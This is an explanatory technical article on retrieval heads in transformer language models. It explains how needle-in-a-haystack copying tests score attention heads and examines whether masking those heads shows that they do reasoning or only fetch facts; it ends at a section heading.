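# Retrieval heads found by needle-in-a-haystack copying tests and their role in long-context reasoning

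## Attention heads, needle tests and the question at issue

Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy words from a language model's input into its output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) named them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They searched models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen) for heads that repeat a planted sentence from a long text, and roughly one head in twenty qualified in each model. When they disabled the strongest of these heads, the models often failed to repeat the sentence. They also tested one model on arithmetic word problems, and disabling the heads made it much worse at solving them step by step, even though the heads had been selected only for copying.

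That last result could mean that the heads do part of the reasoning, or that they only fetch the numbers and facts that other parts of the model reason with. The distinction affects how researchers should describe these heads, and whether a good score on a simple copying test is evidence that a model can reason over a long document.

### How an attention head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds to it. The feed-forward parts of a layer work on one token at a time. Attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explains (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,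 2021). Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

A head reads and it writes, and both words are shorthand for multiplication by matrices that the model learned in training. To read, the head computes a vector called the query, $q_t$, from the state of the current token $t$, and another called the key, $k_j$, from the state of each token $j$ up to that point. A large dot product between query and key means a good match. In the original design by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the head divides each dot product by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. It then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

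$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

To write, the head computes a third vector from each token, the value $v_j$. It averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the current token's state:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first part the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit. They stress that which token a head takes information from is a separate question from what it does with that information.

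Suppose, for example, that the model is about to complete "The secret passphrase is", and the head can attend to three earlier tokens, "garden", "passphrase" and "K7". Keys have length 4, so the divisor is 2. If the dot products are 0, 2 and 4, the scaled scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The attention weights are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the head reads mostly from "K7".

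Whether that helps depends on what the head writes. The model picks its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, which measures how far the final state points in that token's direction. Suppose the head's output matrix turns the three values into vectors that would add 0, 1 and 5 to the logit of "K7" at full weight. After weighting, they add 0, 0.24 and 3.35, so the head raises the right answer's logit by about 3.6. A second head with the same attention weights but a different output matrix might not raise it at all.

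*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which attention is misleading. Two heads read from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". One puts a weight of 0.30 on those words and adds roughly nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the other puts only 0.08 there and adds 1.3. Ranking the two by attention would therefore select the wrong head. This problem hardly arises in plain copying, because the token the head attends to is also the token the model should output.

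Models generate text one token at a time, and at each step the attention heads need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing them, the model stores them in the KV cache. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each key and each value contains 128 numbers, so the cache holds 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at two bytes per number. Wu and colleagues put the total at more than 50 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, compared with less than 1 gigabyte for 2,000 tokens. If only a few heads use the distant part of the cache, engineers could delete most of it for the others. This possibility accounts for much of the practical interest in retrieval heads.

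### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The test used to identify these heads comes from an open-source project, Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). The tester puts a short statement (the needle) somewhere in a long unrelated text (the haystack), asks the model a question that only the needle answers, and checks the reply. The tester repeats this with other needle depths and haystack lengths. The slides from an early run, *LLM Context Length Testing*, report results for GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall began to fall in the longer texts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way into the text.

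Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) point out in *BABILong* that the first version used the same needle every time and had another language model, GPT-3.5, grade answers from 1 to 10. Later versions are stricter. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hides "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters in the text of old books, and counts an answer as right only if it contains exactly those characters. Because they are random, no model can know them from training. Wu and colleagues use ordinary sentences, such as one that says the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They checked by hand that the model could not answer their questions without the needle.

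A retrieval head is an attention head whose strongest attention often falls on the needle token that the model is about to output. Its retrieval score is the share of needle tokens for which this happens. Retrieval heads resemble the induction heads of earlier research in that both copy from the context. When a token A recurs, an induction head attends to the token B that followed A the first time, and so continues the repeated pattern. According to Bayram, an induction head is triggered by a repeated token just before the prediction, while a retrieval head retrieves the span that answers a question, often from far away in the context.

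### Tasks that need more than copying

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In a problem that Wu and colleagues discuss, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres each, 3 times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. A model using a chain of thought would first write that 3 × 3 makes 9 sprints, then that 9 × 60 makes 540 metres. To write the second step, it needs the 60 from the question and the 9 from its own earlier output, and it reaches both through attention to the cache. So even a short problem with no haystack involves some use of earlier text.

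Answering a multi-hop question requires two or more separate facts. Kuratov and colleagues give the sentences "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway", with the question "Where is the milk?" A search for text similar to the question may find the first sentence but miss the second, which contains the answer but doesn't mention milk.

Retrieval can be literal, repeating words from the context, or non-literal, where the answer has to be inferred from what the context says. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a needle test for non-literal retrieval. In an example reproduced in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with the city. This example blurs the distinction a little, because the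 answer, "Yuki", appears in the needle, even though the question and needle share no wording.

Seven datasets recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K: arithmetic word problems at school level, like the one about James.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, mainly a test of knowledge that the model already has.
- MuSiQue: multi-hop questions over several paragraphs of a long supporting text.
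- HotpotQA: multi-hop questions that need two passages each.
- BABILong: twenty kinds of simple story question, with the story's sentences scattered through a long book.
- NoLiMa: needle tests with minimal shared wording between question and needle.
- HELMET: a collection by Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in the paper *HELMET*, of long-context tasks in seven categories, including summarisation and answering with citations, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

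### Disabling a head, and what to compare it with

To find out what a head contributes, researchers disable it and run the task again, a method called ablation or masking. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, so the head adds nothing to the running state. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over many other inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.

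Zeroing a head and replacing its output with the mean can give different results. A head's output has a constant part and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both, whereas mean replacement removes only the variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives a simple example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the state whatever the text says. The later layers have adapted to that 100 in training, so zeroing the head could severely impair the model, even though the head carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would keep the 100, so the model would behave as before.

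Gema and colleagues also use the term "mean ablation", but in their main experiments they replace the head's query rather than its output. The head still produces an output, but its attention no longer depends on the current token and spreads almost evenly over the text. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with those from experiments that replace a head's output with its average.

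Even simply zeroing a head is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, and found that the code zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. The effects it measured barely correlated with those from a correct version (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

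Even if the code is correct, a drop in score after disabling retrieval heads could come from general damage, since a model that has lost fifty heads may do worse at any task. To control for this, researchers disable the same number of randomly chosen heads and compare the scores. On Wu and colleagues' needle test, a long-context version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6 with its 20 strongest retrieval heads masked and 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Bayram found a larger difference, with recall falling from 1.00 to 0.00 when 87 retrieval heads were masked and staying the same when 87 random heads were masked.

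Some layers are also more fragile than others, so random heads may be a poor comparison if they come from different layers than the selected heads. A layer-matched control avoids this problem by drawing the comparison heads from the same layers. Huang used both random and layer-matched controls on a task of completing a repeated four-word sequence. Disabling one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. The probability of the right word therefore fell by about a third, compared with 3% and 5%. Huang chose the heads on one half of the examples and measured the damage on the other half, so that luck in the selection could not inflate the result. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of counting in long texts, also kept selection and testing separate, and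 drew its control heads from the unselected heads where possible.

Passing these controls shows that the chosen heads matter more than others, but not what they matter for. Huang also disabled the same five heads while the model did simple sums, to test whether the damage was specific to copying, and could not establish that it was. The difference from disabling random heads had a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun. GPT-2 small gets none of the sums right even with every head intact, so its accuracy could not fall (a floor effect). Damage became visible only when Huang switched from accuracy to log-probability.

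### Two claims about retrieval heads

Huang ranks the conclusions people draw from such experiments by strength. In the middle is an "intervention effect", which means that disabling the head changes the result. Above it is a "specific causal contribution" to one task, and at the top is a "mechanistic role", which requires an account of what the head computes. The debate about retrieval heads and reasoning is largely about how strong a conclusion the evidence supports.

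The mechanism claim is that retrieval heads perform the reasoning operations. In James's case, they would have to help work out that sprints per session and sessions per week should be multiplied, or help do the multiplication. The shared-bottleneck claim is that the heads only deliver the numbers 3, 3 and 60 to whatever components do that work, and that many different tasks fail when they stop doing so. Under both claims, masking the heads should damage arithmetic with a chain of thought, so that result alone doesn't show which is correct. The line between the claims is also not perfectly sharp. In the question about the milk, something in the model has to turn from the milk to Mary's whereabouts, and one could reasonably call choosing what to fetch next part of the reasoning.

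The two explanations differ in one prediction. A researcher could mask the retrieval heads and then give the model the needed facts by another route, for instance by restating them right before the answer, where heads that attend only to nearby text can pick them up. Accuracy should largely recover if the retrieval heads only deliver input, but it should stay low if they carry out the reasoning, because the model would still get the steps between the facts wrong. The test is fair only if the new route bypasses the masked heads.

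## How copying tests identify retrieval heads

The result of a masking experiment depends on which heads the researcher masks. Many later studies choose retrieval heads with the procedure that Wu and colleagues published as a preprint in April 2024 and revised for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Wu and colleagues guessed that large language models might contain heads that copy only the words needed to answer the question. The idea came from the induction head and from CopyNet, an older type of network whose attention mechanism copies words from the input to the output.

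Developers have since replaced all eleven models in the original study. Other researchers have applied the same score to newer models, and some of the findings differed.

### Scoring a head

Wu and colleagues prepared three needles, each with its own question and haystack. They tested each needle at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and at 10 depths for each length, for a total of 600 tests per model. The model always output its most probable next token.

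At every step of the answer, the program checks where each head's attention is strongest. A head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold:

- The token that the model is writing belongs to the needle.
- The head's largest attention weight falls on a position inside the needle, and that position holds the same token.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) writes this rule as a yes/no test for each generated token. If $w_t$ is the token that the model writes at step $t$, $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ of the input, and $j^*$ is the position with the largest weight, then

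$$c_t(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j^* \text{ is in the needle and } x_{j^*} = w_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The head has to attend to "sandwich" at the step that produces "sandwich", before the word is in the answer. A head that attends to the word the model has just written gets no credit.

The retrieval score for one test is the share of the needle that the head copied in this way. With $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied and $k$ for the needle,

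$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", that each word is one token, and that the model repeats it perfectly. An invented head might behave like this:

| The model writes | The head attends most to | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | 1 |
| a | the first "a" in the needle | 1 |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | 1 |
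| in | the very first token of the input | 0 |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | 1 |
| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | 0 |
| on | an "on" somewhere in the haystack | 0 |
| a | the first "a" in the needle | 1 |
| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | 1 |
| day | "day" in the needle | 1 |

The head copied seven tokens out of ten, so its score for this test is 0.7. It lost credit at "Park" because it attended to a different word in the needle, and at "on" because it attended to an "on" outside the needle. The second "a" counts even though the head attended to the first one, because the rule only requires a matching token somewhere in the needle.

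A head's final score is its average over all the tests, and it counts as a retrieval head if that score is above 0.1. Wu and colleagues describe this threshold both as copying in at least 10% of the test cases and as retrieving at least 10% of the needle's tokens, which aren't equivalent. A head that copies the whole needle in 60 of the 600 tests and none of it in the rest averages 0.1, and so does a head that copies one in ten of the needle's tokens in every test. To separate such cases, Wu and colleagues also report an activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. This would be 0.1 for the first head and 1 for the second. In Llama-2-7B-80K, the long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, and in Yi-6B-200K 36 did.

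If the model fails to find the needle, hardly any head can earn credit, so failed tests lower every head's average score. Gema and colleagues keep only tests in which the model's answer contains more than half of the words in the correct answer. They attribute this filter to Wu and colleagues, whose description of the procedure doesn't mention it.

Finding the strongest heads doesn't take much data. Wu and colleagues report that the ranking of heads stabilizes after a few tests, and that using 100 needles instead of 10 on Mistral 7B gave the same result. Their code's documentation, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms (*Retrieval Head*, 2024), recommends texts of up to 5,000 tokens for users who want quick results.

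### Few heads pass the threshold

In each model, between 45% and 73% of the heads scored zero. Another 25% to 52% scored above zero but no higher than 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% passed that threshold. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5.

The code's documentation lists the ten highest-scoring heads of Llama-2-7B-80K. Head 19 in layer 16 scores 0.94, the next two score 0.92 and 0.80, and the tenth scores 0.40. All ten are in layers 6 to 21 of the model's 32. Six of them, or 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads, score above 0.5. A figure caption in the paper gives "(2.6 + 0.6)%" as the share above 0.5, but this appears to include the heads between 0.1 and 0.5. If so, about 33 of the model's heads score above the 0.1 threshold.

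In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) ran the original script on four newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and two versions of Olmo-3-7B. High scores were again confined to a small part of each model. Copying was spread over more heads in Qwen3 and Olmo-3, however, so after pilot experiments they lowered the threshold to 0.05 for those models. They counted 40 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1 and 79 in Qwen3. The number of retrieval heads in a model therefore depends partly on the threshold a researcher chooses, and the scores have no natural gap at which to set it.

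The proportion of retrieval heads also depends on the model's design. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained small models from scratch that differed only in whether their attention parameters were divided into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They scored only the heads that can attend to the whole text. With 128 numbers per head, an average of 7 heads out of 96 passed the 0.1 threshold, or 7%. With 512 numbers per head, 6.3 out of 24 passed, or 26%. The number of retrieval heads varied much less than the percentage, so the figure of about 5% does not apply to all models. The models with the widest heads did best on a collection of long-context tests, most of them needle tests, although they had slightly fewer retrieval heads than the others.

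Wu and colleagues warned that the sparsity may be specific to the task. A needle test requires little except copying, and they cite other work on general chat in which about half of the heads mattered.

### Related models share their retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues next compared scores between models, matching heads by their position. Llama 2 7B and its long-context version had a correlation of 0.84. For Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version it was 0.87, and for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model probably built from it, 0.91. Between families the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.04. (The paper calls them Spearman correlations in one sentence and Pearson correlations in the next.)

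The high correlations suggest that a model acquires its retrieval heads in its original training, and that later training for chat or longer texts mostly leaves them in place. The low correlations are much less informative because a head's number has no meaning outside its own model. Two training runs from different random starting points could place the same function in different heads, so one would expect correlations near zero even if Llama and Mistral retrieved information in exactly the same way.

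Later experiments mostly support the claim that retrieval heads appear early. Tokui and colleagues scored their models after training on texts of 4,096 tokens and again after further training on texts of 262,144 tokens. The first stage already had 8 of the final 8.3 retrieval heads in models with 256 dimensions per head, 5 of 6.3 in those with 512, but only 4 of 7 in those with the narrowest heads. The two stages are not perfectly comparable because the earlier versions could be scored on long texts only after their attention weights were rescaled.

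In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked retrieval heads in Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B while training extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The number of retrieval heads rose during this training, as did the average score of those present at the start. Long-context training thus seems to strengthen existing retrieval heads and raise the scores of some weaker heads enough for them to count as retrieval heads too.

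### Masking the heads on needle tests

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right token at the right time. To test whether the model relies on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, starting with the highest scores, and gave the model needles they had not used for detection. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with 20 retrieval heads masked. With 50 masked, about 5% of the total, its score fell below 50, as did those of Mixtral 8x7B and Yi-6B-200K. Masking random heads lowered scores much less in all three models. The same was true of Jamba, which combines attention with a different kind of layer.

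The kind of error is as informative as the size of the drop. Wu and colleagues distinguish three:

- In incomplete retrieval the model repeats part of the needle, for example "Go to Dolores park on a sunny day" without the sandwich.
- In hallucination it makes up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.
- In wrong extraction it repeats something irrelevant from the haystack.

Masking the heads with scores above 0.4, which are only the top nine or ten in Llama-2-7B-80K, first produced incomplete answers. Masking more heads made hallucinations more common. This order makes sense if different heads cover different parts of the needle, so that the weaker heads can still retrieve fragments after the strongest ones are masked.

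The models sometimes failed even with no heads masked, and the retrieval heads' attention differed with the type of failure. When a model extracted the wrong information, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. When it hallucinated, they attended mostly to the first tokens of the input, which are called an "attention sink" because heads often attend to them even though the tokens contribute little information. This evidence is only correlational, but it agrees with the masking results.

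Wu and colleagues don't say that they matched the random heads to the retrieval heads by layer, and the strongest retrieval heads of Llama-2-7B-80K are all in the middle two-thirds of the model. Part of the difference could therefore come from which layers lost heads. That part is probably small, because general damage would be expected to make a model's sentences worse, and these models wrote fluent sentences with the wrong content.

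The other weakness is that the larger masks include heads that aren't retrieval heads under the paper's own definition. If 3% to 6% of heads pass the threshold, a model with 1,024 heads has between about 31 and 61 retrieval heads, so masking the top 100 also masks at least 39 heads that don't qualify. Results for 100 heads therefore show the effect of masking the 100 heads that copy most often, even though many of them rarely copy anything.

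### Questions about news articles

The needle test is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tried a task closer to ordinary use. They took paragraphs from recent news articles and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each one. They then put the questions to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was unlikely to know the answers from training because the news was recent. They scored its answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With every head intact, the model scored 55.7.

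| Heads masked | F1, retrieval heads masked | F1, random heads masked | Drop against random masking | Drop against no masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 | 23.1 | 23.4 |

The paper's text reports reductions of "9.2% and 23.1%" without naming the baseline. The values in its figure show that these are differences from random masking, measured in points rather than percentages. Compared with the intact model, the F1 score fell by 8.2 and 23.4 points, or 15% and 42% of its original value. The choice of baseline matters little here because masking random heads changed the score by at most a point.

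So the effect extends to natural documents and to questions that were not used to select the heads. But answering these questions still consists mainly of finding a phrase in a paragraph and repeating it, so the result provides little evidence about tasks in which the model has to work something out from what it finds. The model also kept more than half of its original score with 100 heads masked, so it must have reached some answers in other ways, whether through the remaining heads or by guessing from the question.

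### What the score leaves out

Wu and colleagues believe that retrieval heads do more than copy, citing tests with paraphrasing and step-by-step reasoning, but the score measures only a narrow form of copying.

The copying test credits a head only when the token being copied gets more of the head's attention than any other token. Suppose the model is copying "sandwich". A head that puts a weight of 0.45 on the first token of the input and 0.40 on "sandwich" gets no credit, although it reads a good deal from "sandwich". Another head, which spreads its attention over thousands of tokens, gets full credit if its largest weight is 0.05 on "sandwich", an eighth of the first head's weight on that word.

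The score also requires an exact match. A head that attends to "Paris" and helps the model write "France" gets no credit. To measure the effect of this rule, Gema and colleagues applied it to both ordinary needles and NoLiMa's non-literal ones. The best head averaged 0.97 on the ordinary needles and 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the gap to the scoring rule rather than a difference in how the heads behave.

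If they kept the original formula, some of that gap may arise because the formula divides by the length of the whole needle. In one of their examples, the needle has 12 tokens and the answer is a name. If the name took three tokens, a head that copied it perfectly would score only 0.25. That is still far above 0.03, so the exact-match requirement probably explains much of the rest. Other researchers have responded with different detection rules, including the one in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve* (2025).

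The score doesn't depend on what the head writes into the model's state. Gema and colleagues prove that, for a single test step on an ordinary needle, the copying rule agrees with their own score, which does account for the head's output, if three conditions hold approximately. The head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to, it must leave the logits of other tokens nearly unchanged, and the head's attention must be concentrated on one position. An ideal copying head meets all three, but the rule doesn't check any of them, so a head could attend to each word of the needle at the right step and still contribute nothing to the answer. The masking results make this unlikely for the top heads as a group, but they don't rule it out for individual heads.

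Finally, the program records attention only while the model is writing its answer, so heads that act only while the model is reading the text score zero. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, for example, an induction head works only if a head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the one before it. Copying fails without the earlier head, even though that head never copies anything into the answer itself. Wu and colleagues interpret a score of zero as a sign that the head serves some purpose other than retrieval, but such a head could be essential to retrieval.

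## Masking retrieval heads during chain-of-thought reasoning

The claim that chain-of-thought reasoning needs retrieval heads comes from one experiment by Wu and colleagues. They masked the 50 or 100 heads with the highest retrieval scores in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model they had used for the news questions. They tested it on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MMLU (exam questions) and MuSiQue (multi-hop questions), prompting once for a chain of thought and once for only the answer. As a control, they masked 50 or 100 random heads instead.

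In the table, GSM8K and MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers, and MuSiQue scores are F1. The gap is the score with random heads masked minus the score with retrieval heads masked, so a positive gap means masking retrieval heads lowered the score more.

| Task and prompt | No masking | 50 retrieval | 50 random | Gap at 50 | 100 retrieval | 100 random | Gap at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
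| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 11.5 | 24.8 | 29.3 | 4.5 |
| MuSiQue, chain of thought | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | −1.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 0.2 |
| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.9 | −1.1 | 14.6 | 12.5 | −2.1 |

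Wu and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought depends on retrieval heads because the model has to keep fetching details from the question. They suggest that when the model answers at once, it relies mainly on knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers, and masking the heads makes little difference. The GSM8K scores with a chain of thought fit this explanation well, but the other results are less clear. With a chain of thought and 100 retrieval heads masked, the model solved 2.0% of the GSM8K problems, about as many as when it wrote no reasoning, so masking removed the entire benefit of the chain of thought.

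### Random masking also does a lot of damage

Masking 100 random heads had hardly affected the same model on the news questions, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K with a chain of thought from 45.1 to 21.3. Written reasoning is evidently much easier to disrupt than copying a phrase from an article, and a large part of the drop after masking retrieval heads may have nothing to do with retrieval. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 23.0 points, compared with 10.7 for 50 random heads. With 100 heads masked, the drops were 43.1 and 23.8 points. By this measure, masking the same number of any heads would cause roughly half of the drop seen on GSM8K with retrieval heads.

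MMLU has four options per question, so a model that picks a letter at random scores about 25%. Only the part of the score above 25 can reflect knowledge or reasoning, and without masking that part was 18.6 points. Masking 50 retrieval heads left 1.1 of those points, while masking 50 random heads left 12.6. This strong result is in some ways clearer than the one for GSM8K. The comparison is much less useful with 100 heads masked, because the score with retrieval heads masked can't fall much further and the score with random heads masked has dropped to 29.3.

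Masking retrieval heads hardly changed the multi-hop scores on MuSiQue. Masking 50 lowered F1 by 2.1 points, and masking 100 lowered it by 1.5. Masking 50 random heads raised it by 2.8 points, which gives some idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on chain-of-thought reasoning as significant without making an exception for MuSiQue. The unmasked model also did worse on this dataset with a chain of thought (11.4) than without one (17.2), although they had expected it to help.

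One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues gave the model the questions without the supporting paragraphs. They don't say whether they did, and their code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms covers head detection and the needle test but not these benchmarks. Without the paragraphs, the prompt would contain little to retrieve, so a flat result would be expected. The low scores could also come from the F1 measure, which lowers the score of a correct but wordy answer. Either way, this experiment provides almost no evidence about multi-hop reasoning.

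Each condition has only one score, with no indication of how much it would change with another set of random heads. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the random masking with several sets of heads in a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 100 random heads masked, accuracy on MuSiQue with a chain of thought and the supporting text averaged 44.8, with a spread of 9.2 points either way. If Mistral's scores vary by a similar amount, the gaps of 4.5 and 1.4 in the table could easily be due to chance, though the gap of 19.3 on GSM8K probably isn't.

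As on the needle test, a mask of 100 heads probably includes many that don't count as retrieval heads. *DeCoRe* reports that in a slightly newer version of the same Mistral model, the 50th-ranked head scores only 0.09. The larger mask also removes about a tenth of the model's heads. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a vision-language model with 10% of its heads masked often repeated the same phrase until it ran out of space, so they masked 5% instead. They selected heads by a different rule, but masking 100 heads here could cause the same problem, so the 50-head results are better evidence.

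### Answer-only prompting is a weak comparison

The contrast between prompts with and without chain-of-thought is central to Wu and colleagues' argument. If masking retrieval heads hurts performance on a task only when the model writes out its reasoning, then something about that reasoning must depend on those heads.

GSM8K can't show how much masking retrieval heads harms answers given without reasoning. Mistral solved only 2.5% of the problems when it had to answer at once, so masking could lower its score by at most 2.5 points (a floor effect). *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* has the same problem, since accuracy before masking was only 13% to 29% on the tasks where the model answered without reasoning first.

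MuSiQue is also weak evidence, since its scores are low under both prompts and masking random heads did slightly more harm than masking retrieval heads when the model gave only an answer. The remaining benchmark, MMLU, gives clearer evidence. With 50 retrieval heads masked, the model scored 57.2 if it answered immediately and 26.1 if it reasoned first. It could therefore still process the question and the four options and retained the information needed to choose between them, so the failure arose while it was generating its reasoning.

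It might have lost track of details in the question, as Wu and colleagues believe. But a chain of thought is also much longer than a single letter, and every additional token is another opportunity for a damaged model to go wrong. Suppose a solution takes 100 tokens, each token has the same small chance $p$ of containing an error, and any error ruins the answer. The share of previously correct solutions that survive masking is then

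$$(1-p)^{100}$$

On GSM8K, the model kept 76% of its original accuracy with 50 random heads masked and 49% with 50 retrieval heads masked. The formula gives these figures if $p$ is 0.27% for random heads and 0.71% for retrieval heads. Neither error rate would be noticeable in a one-token answer. The numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and models sometimes correct them. Still, they show that a difference of less than half a percentage point per token can produce a 12-point gap in final accuracy. On this account, retrieval heads would still matter more than random heads, but not necessarily because reasoning has a special need for them.

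A third possible explanation, specific to multiple-choice questions, is that the masked model reaches a conclusion but can't find the matching letter among the options. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes this failure in Qwen2.5 7B after masking 25 "retrieval-transition heads", which the researchers believe connect a multilingual model's internal reasoning to words in the target language. The model correctly calculated −9 but couldn't pick out the option with that value. The researchers did not see such failures after masking 25 ordinary retrieval heads. This counts somewhat against the third explanation, although even the smaller mask in the Mistral experiment covered 50 heads.

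On MMLU, chain-of-thought reasoning lowered the unmasked model's score from 57.0 to 43.6, so the task measures how well the heads support reasoning that was already hurting performance. Of the three benchmarks, only GSM8K showed any benefit from a chain of thought, but the answer-only comparison fails there.

### The same comparison with the facts in the prompt

Gema, Jin and colleagues ran a better version of the multi-hop test in an appendix to *DeCoRe*. They selected heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the original needle procedure and tested the model on MuSiQue with and without supporting text, and with and without a chain of thought. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected phrase.

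| MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No masking | 50 retrieval | 50 random | Gap at 50 | 100 retrieval | 100 random | Gap at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplied, chain of thought | 69.84 | 47.37 | 64.87 | 17.50 | 23.34 | 44.79 | 21.45 |
| Text supplied, answer only | 58.83 | 46.67 | 55.65 | 8.98 | 38.85 | 48.34 | 9.49 |
| No text, chain of thought | 14.61 | 13.24 | 12.84 | −0.40 | 7.32 | 7.43 | 0.11 |
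| No text, answer only | 7.41 | 6.29 | 6.08 | −0.21 | 5.63 | 5.25 | −0.38 |

Masking retrieval heads did much more damage than masking random heads when the model had the supporting text, even if it gave only an answer. Without the text, there was little difference between the two, even if the model wrote a chain of thought. Retrieval heads thus seem to matter more than other heads only when the prompt contains facts that the model needs. Answer-only prompting probably appeared immune to masking in the Mistral experiment because MMLU supplies no facts to look up and the GSM8K scores were already too low to fall much further.

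With text supplied, chain of thought still roughly doubled the gap between masking retrieval heads and masking random heads, from 9 points to between 17 and 21. With 50 retrieval heads masked, the model did no better with reasoning than without, and with 100 masked it did much worse. This supports a modified version of the original claim, in which reasoning makes the model more dependent on retrieval heads when it reasons about something in its input.

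The third row of the table fits poorly with the original explanation. A model that reasons without supporting text still has to refer to the question and to its own earlier steps, yet its accuracy fell no more when retrieval heads were masked than when random heads were. This is limited evidence, since the unmasked model was right only 14.6% of the time and a modest difference could go unnoticed. But accuracy fell by half with 100 heads masked, so there was room for a large effect to appear.

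Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text. They selected heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant evidence, then tested the model on four sets of visual reasoning and mathematics problems. Masking these heads lowered accuracy by an average of 38.8 points with a chain of thought and 24.3 points without. Masking random heads lowered it much less. As in *DeCoRe*, direct answers also suffered, and many of the questions again depend on something in the prompt, such as a diagram. Li and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning needs repeated reference to the evidence, but they acknowledge that the larger drop may occur only because the model generates more text with the heads masked.

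### Two wrong answers, step by step

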